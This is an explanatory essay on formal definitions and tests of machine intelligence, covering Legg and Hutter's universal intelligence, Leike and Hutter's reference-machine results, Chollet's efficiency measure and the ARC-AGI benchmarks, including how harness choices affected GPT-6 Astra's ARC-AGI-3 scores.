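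The formula measures success by reward. Some researchers go further and claim that reward maximization explains intelligence, but the formula doesn't depend on that claim.

### Building the formula

The agent and the environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the sight of the coins is the observation and the money is the reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal to a dog, or to many machines, but can reward the right behaviour.

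We could measure how well an agent does in one environment by adding up its rewards, but the result would depend on when we stopped. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per turn. Another earns 0.2 per turn while it explores for 80 turns, and 1 per turn after that. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, the prize in the coin game could be 1/2 in the first round and halve in each later round. A player who always guessed one head could then expect 1/2 in total, because two fair coins show exactly one head half the time. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

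A single environment is not enough to measure intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that in any environment without randomness, an agent that ignores everything it sees can match any other agent's total by performing the same actions in the same order. Legg and Hutter therefore include every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. The program can include chance events, as in the coin game, if it can calculate their probabilities.

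There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, in line with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Someone who continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a more complicated rule also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

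Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because there is no pattern for a shorter program to use. An environment μ with a complexity of K(μ) bits has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves its weight.

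A complex environment can still be easy. If an agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does, it doesn't need to understand anything else about its environment.

The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ(π), is its expected reward in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, added up over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents, X and Y:

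| Environment | Complexity | Weight | X's expected reward | Y's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

X scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 = 0.116, and Y scores 0.4/8 + 0.9/64 = 0.064. Y has the higher plain average, but X is more intelligent on this measure because A counts eight times as much as B.

### Which agents score well

An agent that acts at random usually scores low, since it can't use even the simplest pattern. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has little weight as an environment because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple learning program would score higher. This program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, usually repeats whatever worked best, and occasionally tries something else.

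A program that also plans ahead does better still. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. They suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

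A giant look-up table could score well too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that an agent could come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's early moves. Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they don't care whether success comes from a clever method or an absurdly large table. Their position makes sense if the aim is to describe powerful machines, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Chollet instead objects that the measure rewards skill rather than learning.

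### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A list-sorting task takes a short program in a language designed for lists and a longer one in a language designed for geometry. Suppose that on another reference machine A takes 6 bits and B takes 3. X now scores 0.9/64 + 0.2/8 = 0.039, and Y scores 0.4/64 + 0.9/8 = 0.119. Y now counts as more intelligent than X, although neither agent has changed.

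A theorem limits how much the choice of machine affects Kolmogorov complexity. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs if we put a translation program in front of them, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translation program to the complexity. The choice therefore does little harm when we predict a sequence. A bad choice may cause some extra mistakes at the start, but their number is limited, and they matter less as the sequence goes on. The choice can do more harm when we compare agents, because a difference of three bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by eight, which was enough to reverse the order of X and Y.

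Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter later proved that it can be as large as you like. They treat the choice of machine as a choice of weights, with the condition that every computable environment gets some weight. In plain words, their main theorem is this:

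*Take any behaviour that a computer could carry out, and any small number ε above zero. There is a choice of weights for which that behaviour is always the best one, as long as the agent can expect a future reward of more than ε from continuing with it.*

The behaviour could be doing nothing. The proof then works as follows, with ε = 0.01:

1. Start with an ordinary set of weights.
2. Add a special environment that is just like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever.
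3. Give the special environment a weight of 1/2, and shrink the ordinary weights until they add up to no more than 0.005.
4. An agent that has done nothing so far can't tell the special environment from the ordinary ones, so what it observes never makes the special environment less likely. The odds remain 100 to 1 that it is in the special environment.
5. If the agent acts, it gets nothing in the special environment and at most 1 in the others, so it can expect at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If it goes on doing nothing, it can expect more than 0.01. So it should do nothing.

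Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" because an agent's score depends so heavily on the choice of weights. They find that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible under some choice of weights. Some weights also give AIXI a score of almost zero while giving another agent almost 1. If engineers could build AIXI but chose its weights badly, it might get nearly the lowest possible score on an ordinary machine.

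The theorem does not show that every reference machine gives absurd results. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that a short program be enough to translate between the machine and one we already trust, but then we would have to choose the trusted machine. The requirement might not even exclude the machine that favours doing nothing, since a very short program can describe doing nothing.

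The theorem also leaves the scores definite once researchers have agreed on a machine. Anyone who does the arithmetic correctly will find that X beats Y on the first machine. A cost-of-living index is similarly definite once statisticians have chosen the basket of goods. But universal intelligence loses its main advantage over a list of human abilities, because somebody still has to choose the weights.

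Some guarantees hold on every machine. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible in any computable environment, because it keeps exploring. But it explores even when it knows that an action is very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it can satisfy the guarantee by entering a trap where its actions no longer make any difference. Leike and Hutter doubt that meeting such a guarantee is a good standard for intelligence.

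### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, since no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of them never finish running, and no general method can identify all of those.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check for only some patterns. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of checks, someone could construct one that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. On this view, it is better to keep the definition and improve the tests.

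Legg and Veness developed a test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated short programs at random in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, to which they added a ninth that produces random symbols. Each program served as an environment. Longer programs were less likely to be generated, so simple environments automatically counted for more, and the researchers did not need to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded programs that ran for too long, let each agent interact with the rest, and averaged its rewards. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

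When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected. A program that only tracked which action had the highest average reward scored better than random action. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that also takes the current observation into account, did better still. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, did best. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, though the others kept the same order. So even on a single reference machine, the ranking can depend on how long the trials last.

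Legg and Veness also changed how many symbols the programs could read and write, and the order in which they gave the observation and the reward, and got much the same results. This is mildly reassuring about the reference machine, but the changes were small variations on one language. Legg and Veness call dependence on the machine perhaps the "most worrying" potential problem, and want tests on other machines. They also judge the scores by whether they rank the agents in the order researchers already expected. It would be more impressive if the scores predicted how well the agents did at something else.

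### The cost of thinking

In the formula, the environment waits for the agent to act, however long that takes. Suppose one program finds the best route for an ambulance after calculating for a week, and another finds a fairly good route in a second. The first program gets the higher score, even though its answer would come too late to help the patient.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a standard that takes account of this, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environments. The time a program spends computing matters because its environment can change in the meantime. A rough, quick method may be bounded optimal on a slow computer but not on a faster one, where a more careful method could finish in time.

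Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". There is no need to mention such limits if nothing can escape them, and if some future machine did escape them, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

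The rat example is a good objection to dividing an agent's achievements by the size of its brain, but Russell instead asks whether a better program could have run on the same hardware. The claim that limits are superfluous is partly right, since a real agent with too little memory will make worse choices and earn less reward. The claim fails for time, because an environment that waits for the agent can't penalize slowness. Researchers could fix this by letting the environment carry on while the agent thinks, without giving up the idea that intelligence is success in many environments.

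Bounded optimality has the opposite weakness as a measure of intelligence. The program in a pocket calculator may well be the best possible for its chip and purpose, yet the calculator can do very little. Bounded optimality is useful for choosing between two programs for the same robot, but success is a better measure of what a machine can do, as long as the test limits its time.

### People and a simple program take the same test

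In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" intelligence test, meant to work for people, other animals, machines and even extraterrestrials, however slow or fast they are. The tester can stop at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test lasts. The test adjusts the difficulty of its environments to suit the agent, and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

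*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version of this test, without the adaptation or the measurement of speed, to compare Q-learning with 20 people. They were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and updates it after every step.

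Each test had seven exercises, in which the agent moved between cells. The first exercise had three cells and the last had nine. Exercises lasted 20 to 80 steps. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the same cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The agent could see both characters but had to work out which was which and then learn the pattern. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, while the program received the same information as data.

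The score was the average reward per step, between −1 and 1, and random moves would average zero. People scored 0.237 and Q-learning scored 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or for any particular size of exercise. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

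The experiment tested only 20 people, so it can't show that people and Q-learning are equally good at the task. It also somewhat favoured the program, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best. But even if people had scored a little higher, the result would have been awkward for anyone who took the score as a measure of general intelligence.

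Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test was probably not general enough. They mostly attribute this to how the test selects environments. If simple environments are the most likely to be selected, few will require social skills, build on earlier knowledge, or react to what the agent does. Legg and Veness attribute the result to the patterns, which were simple and random and so suited algorithms better than people. They also think the test departed too far from universal intelligence to count as an approximation of it.

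We can distrust the test without relying on any definition of intelligence. This matters because one could otherwise complain that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected it only because the result contradicted their belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If the scores measured a general ability to reach goals, people and Q-learning should do about equally well in many other environments. But the same people could also teach a class or find their way around a foreign city, and this program could do neither. The test measured how well they followed Good and avoided Evil, and its scores were a poor guide to how they would do at anything else.

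### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. For example, he thinks humans play chess terribly because they can't remember and search enough moves.

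Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in what it learns. But he said the brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, a system with its kind of architecture could learn anything computable. He also thought it more remarkable that humans invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

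LeCun and Hassabis agree about more than this exchange suggests. Both think that human brains have limits and that computers play chess better than people do. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said, in separate remarks at Davos, that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun seems to use "general" in their argument to mean equally good at everything, while Hassabis uses it to mean able in principle to learn anything.

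Neither meaning is very useful for comparing agents. If being general requires being equally good at everything, nothing is general, and a person is no more general than Deep Blue. Yet a person who loses every game of chess can learn draughts in an afternoon, which Deep Blue could not do without new programming. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited memory would meet it, because it could run any program, including any program for learning, even though it couldn't find the right program by itself. It is more useful to compare agents by how much they can learn with the time and data they actually have.

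Hassabis had in mind the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. Roughly, they show that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average. Wolpert proved similar results about learning. For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. If the agent always predicts that the second digit will repeat, it is right about four of them: 000, 011, 100 and 111. If it always predicts the opposite, it is right about the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each possible pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

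Now suppose that 000 and 111 each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. The rule that the digit repeats is right two-thirds of the time, and the opposite rule one-third. The first rule works better because its assumption that digits repeat is usually true in this world.

So the theorems imply that no agent can learn successfully without some assumptions about its environment, as Hassabis conceded. They don't imply that all agents do equally well in our world, where patterns are common, or that a system can't be good at a very wide range of tasks. Legg and Hutter make a similar reply to critics who say the theorems rule out universal intelligence. Their formula doesn't give every environment the same weight, so the theorems don't apply to it. Legg and Hutter allow that someone might prove a more general limit on how well any computable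 agent can do.

Leike and Hutter prove that, however environments are weighted, for any two agents that behave differently there is a computable environment where the first does better and another where the second does. Such an environment can give both agents the same rewards until they choose different actions, then give full reward to one and nothing to the other. So no agent, not even AIXI, does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Anyone who says that one agent is more generally intelligent than another has to give some environments more weight than others.

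Specifying the environments would also make LeCun and Hassabis's dispute more precise. Legg and Veness generated environments from random programs and found many of those from programs about 30 symbols long incomprehensible. If people were given a thousand of these environments and a thousand jobs that humans have done, they would probably learn most of the jobs and very few of the environments. LeCun could call that ability specialized and Hassabis could call it general while agreeing about what people can do.

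## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

By the time Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but hardly anything about how people think. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, used cases like this to argue that skill at a task does not show intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills.

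### How developers can buy skill

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill for a machine with built-in knowledge or with practice. For example, an engineer can solve a question from an IQ test and write the solution into a program. The program will answer correctly, but only the engineer has done anything intelligent. As an example of skill gained through practice, Chollet imagines a program that stores the situations it has met in a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, yet it would be no better at learning the next one.

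This program is a close relative of Block's look-up table, but a tester could expose it without looking inside, simply by changing the game.

In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. This reasoning fails for a machine that acquired its skills differently from how people do. Chollet could accept Chen and colleagues' point that a slow learner may end up just as skilled, because he measures how efficiently a system learns.

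### The measure, term by term

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the learner is the training method, and the trained network is what he calls a skill program. Skill is that program's average score in new situations. The other terms rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter used to weight environments.

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well enough is 100 bits long. The learner's priors are the share of those bits that its starting knowledge supplies, so knowledge that is useless for the game adds almost nothing. If we could write the program by adding only 80 bits to what the learner contains before training, the learner's priors are 0.2.

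Experience is the relevant information the learner receives during training, again measured as a share of the 100 bits. Information counts only while it is new to the learner. If a quick learner absorbs everything in ten rounds, ninety more rounds of the same material add nothing to its experience, whereas all hundred rounds count for a slow learner that needs them.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the bits needed to solve a task that are still missing when we combine the learner's starting knowledge with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them labels points above zero "true" and the rest "false". If the next point, at −0.1, is true, that rule fails, but a learner that remembered both training points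 and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

For a single task, the measure comes to this:

efficiency = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Two hypothetical learners reach the same skill, counted as 1, on a game with a difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0. The slow learner needs experience of 0.8, so its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Roughly speaking, both started with 20 of the 100 bits and had to work out 50 for themselves. The quick learner took the other 30 from training, while the slow one needed 80 bits' worth of training because it had to see the same things repeatedly.

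Chollet calculates a system's intelligence by averaging over many tasks and over the ways training might go, counting a training run that never reaches the required skill as zero. He weights each task by the value someone places on being good at it. These values are a choice, like Legg and Hutter's weights, but Chollet thinks we should openly choose tasks that matter to people. In his view, the human mind is as specialized as the human body, which can climb mountains and swim across lakes but could not survive on Venus. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

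Under the formula, if the shortest rule that fits 2, 4, 6, 8 also gives the right fifth number, the task has no generalization difficulty, and solving it adds nothing to the learner's score. Chollet accepts this odd result because a task where old behaviour keeps working requires no adaptation. But finding the shortest rule can be very hard, as it often is in science, and the formula doesn't count the thinking this takes, only the information the learner needs.

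### Wang's definition

Pei Wang equates intelligence with adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources. A system's knowledge is insufficient when it meets problems it has no sure method for solving. Its resources are insufficient when it can't consider everything relevant before it has to act. A program that sorts lists by a guaranteed method is not intelligent by this definition, however fast it is. It isn't intelligent by Chollet's definition either, because it learns nothing.

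Chollet's and Wang's definitions treat time differently. Suppose one robot learns to open an unfamiliar door in two attempts but calculates for a week between them, while another learns in twenty attempts within a minute. Chollet's formula gives the first robot the higher score because it needed less experience, though he mentions time, computation, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add. For Wang, a system shows intelligence by adapting under constraints, including too little time, so a robot that can take a week over every door has not yet had the chance to show it. But his definition, as it stands, gives no way to score two systems that both adapt under those constraints. A tester could take both definitions into account by setting a time limit and counting the attempts.

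### From the formula to the ARC tests

Nobody can calculate the terms in Chollet's formula for a trained LLM. They depend on shortest programs, as universal intelligence does, and even a rough estimate of an LLM's priors would require knowing how much of the solution to a new puzzle is already present in billions of numbers set by training. Everything useful in the training text counts as priors if the learner is the finished LLM, and as experience if the learner is the untrained network. The formula adds priors and experience together, so the text lowers the LLM's score either way, but a tester who records only what happens during the test leaves it out.

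Chollet said in 2019 that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, can learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. The system that needs less experience is then the more intelligent one.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, along these lines. In each task, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The 1,000 tasks all differ, and Chollet kept 200 of them secret. The tasks require only the kind of knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with.

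The score is the share of tasks solved, so it measures skill after a fixed amount of experience, not how much experience a learner needs. Chollet also admitted that he had not measured generalization difficulty or shown that the scores predict anything outside the test. Although the tasks require little knowledge, a test-taker can use much more. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of a 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on the second version of the test. A program called CompressARC, which has only 76,000 adjustable values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. It ranks far below an LLM that solves 90%, but by Chollet's formula it might be more intelligent because it starts with much less knowledge.

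ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, with rules that involve several steps or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

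with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. This is much closer to Chollet's idea, because each action is a piece of experience. But the score still ignores priors, and thinking between actions is free.

### Low scores, then high ones

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make meaningful progress on his test. He expected a solution to come from systems that write and combine small programs. The table shows what happened to each version of the test.

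| Test | Released | Early result | Best result by September 2026 or shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Below 20% until 2024 | Over 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% for the 2025 competition winner, with limited computing power | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Scores at launch are low partly because ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, designs each version around tasks that people can do and current AI systems can't. Low launch scores on three versions in a row therefore don't show that machines have a permanent weakness.

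ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every task does not mean that each person can solve them all. Vahdati and colleagues cite studies in which the average person solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 60% of ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. The sets of tasks were not identical, but the average person is no longer clearly ahead on either test.

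Some conclusions drawn from the low scores have not lasted. Vahdati and colleagues found that methods of every kind did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. Their survey goes up to February 2026, and five months later Opus 5's scores on the two tests were only seven points apart.

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to about 30% in less than six months. The Decoder first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and in April a revision of ARC Prize's paper gave 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% in July. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called this score scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good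 compared with other models. He expected models to master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July.

The early failures show how prior knowledge can hurt. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes models mistaking new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong theory. Chollet's priors term adds almost no penalty for irrelevant knowledge, but misleading knowledge still lowers efficiency because the learner needs more experience to recover from it.

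### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unpublished games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations to fit its memory. The table gives Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort, with the cost of the run to the nearest thousand dollars.

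| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

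TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which did not come from that harness.

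In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. With reasoning preserved and old material summarized, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from logs of human play that the average human tester scored 48%. People can supposedly solve all the games, but the squared formula sharply reduces the score for extra actions, so someone who needs 40% more actions than the baseline scores only 51% on a level.

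In Chollet's terms, a harness that erases what the learner has worked out increases the experience it needs, because it has to work the same things out again. A person who lost their train of thought after every move and had only brief notes would also play badly. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can learn when people use it as OpenAI intended, while the Standard score is better for comparing companies because every model is tested under the same conditions.

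A harness can also contain the solution to a task. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The skill in the familiar game came largely from whoever made the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. This distinction is reasonable, but outsiders can apply it only if they can inspect the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with an open-source harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, so the claim needs an independent test on unpublished games.

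### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launching ARC-AGI-3. Its human baseline for each level is now the median number of actions taken by the players who finished. Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

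This is direct evidence about experience, one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula, but it does not show that Astra learns more efficiently overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game has a generalization difficulty of 0.5. A person who has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3 has an efficiency of 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0. A machine that needs half the experience but starts with priors of 0.6 has an efficiency of only 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.67. Its score would probably be even lower, because its greater starting knowledge would also reduce the generalization difficulty. Nobody knows the real values for Astra.

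People also remain much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because it treats cost as a key part of efficiency. Astra has not caught up with people by that standard, but Chollet's formula does not include cost.

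### Do the scores refute the sceptics, the test or the definition?

Predictions that LLM-based systems couldn't learn these games without instructions were wrong, and ARC Prize was wrong about action efficiency. LeCun could still say that the games are too close to the models' training to count. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

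If he is right, Anthropic produced some of that skill through practice. The result doesn't show whether OpenAI did the same with Astra. To find out, a tester could give Astra and a group of people a kind of game that has never been public, and count their actions again.

Whether the test has failed depends on what high scores predict. Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level results on his original test could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative, and said that unforeseen shortcuts might prove him wrong. Researchers can now check, for example by showing people and high-scoring models the same three examples of an unfamiliar office procedure and seeing who can carry it out. If the models failed, the puzzles would be a poor test of general learning, even if they were a good test of the ability to learn puzzles.

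ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which is consistent with its co-founders' statement at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so doing well at them leaves most human skills untested. No single success can establish that a system can acquire *any* skill a human can, though one fair counterexample would refute it. Sol's score of 7.8% was a doubtful counterexample because the harness kept erasing what the model had worked out.

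None of these scores refutes Chollet's definition, since nobody has calculated the quantities in it. The definition also does not imply that machines will do badly. It could still fail in the way Carnap described, by giving an exact measure that predicts nothing else. If models that learn games in few actions were no quicker than other models at learning languages, software or laboratory procedures, there would be little reason to speak of learning efficiency as a single property. Chollet could reply by limiting the measure to a narrower range of tasks, but it would then measure something less like intelligence.

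### Do learned skills last?

In Chollet's formula, the learner begins every task with only its built-in knowledge, so a system could score well even if it forgot each task as soon as it was finished. He says researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) presents a test of whether skills last.

Their main test uses 25 puzzle rules from ARC-AGI-1. The learner meets 200 puzzles in a row, eight for each rule, and a rule often disappears for about thirty puzzles before it returns. A program generates fresh grids each time, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The learner can try an answer or ask for a demonstration. Each wrong answer or demonstration counts as 1 unit, and failing to solve the puzzle counts as 16. A learner that asks for three demonstrations, makes one mistake and then succeeds has used 4 of its 16 units,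 or 25%. Chollet proposed a similar interactive test in 2019, in which the score would be the amount of feedback a learner needs.

After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the learner and tested it on new puzzles with the same 25 rules, then on 100 tasks with new rules. They compared it with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. The table shows how much lower the costs were for each version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small LLM, than for its wiped copy.

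| What the system keeps | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the model writes for itself | −1% | −1% |
| Every demonstration, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to the model's weights | 57% | 29% |

For the last row, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to imitate a stronger model called GLM-5.3 Flash. With its harness, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 tasks with new rules before this training and between 47 and 52 afterwards. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness, since Qwen had solved 31 without one, but the rest suggests that it had become better at this kind of puzzle.

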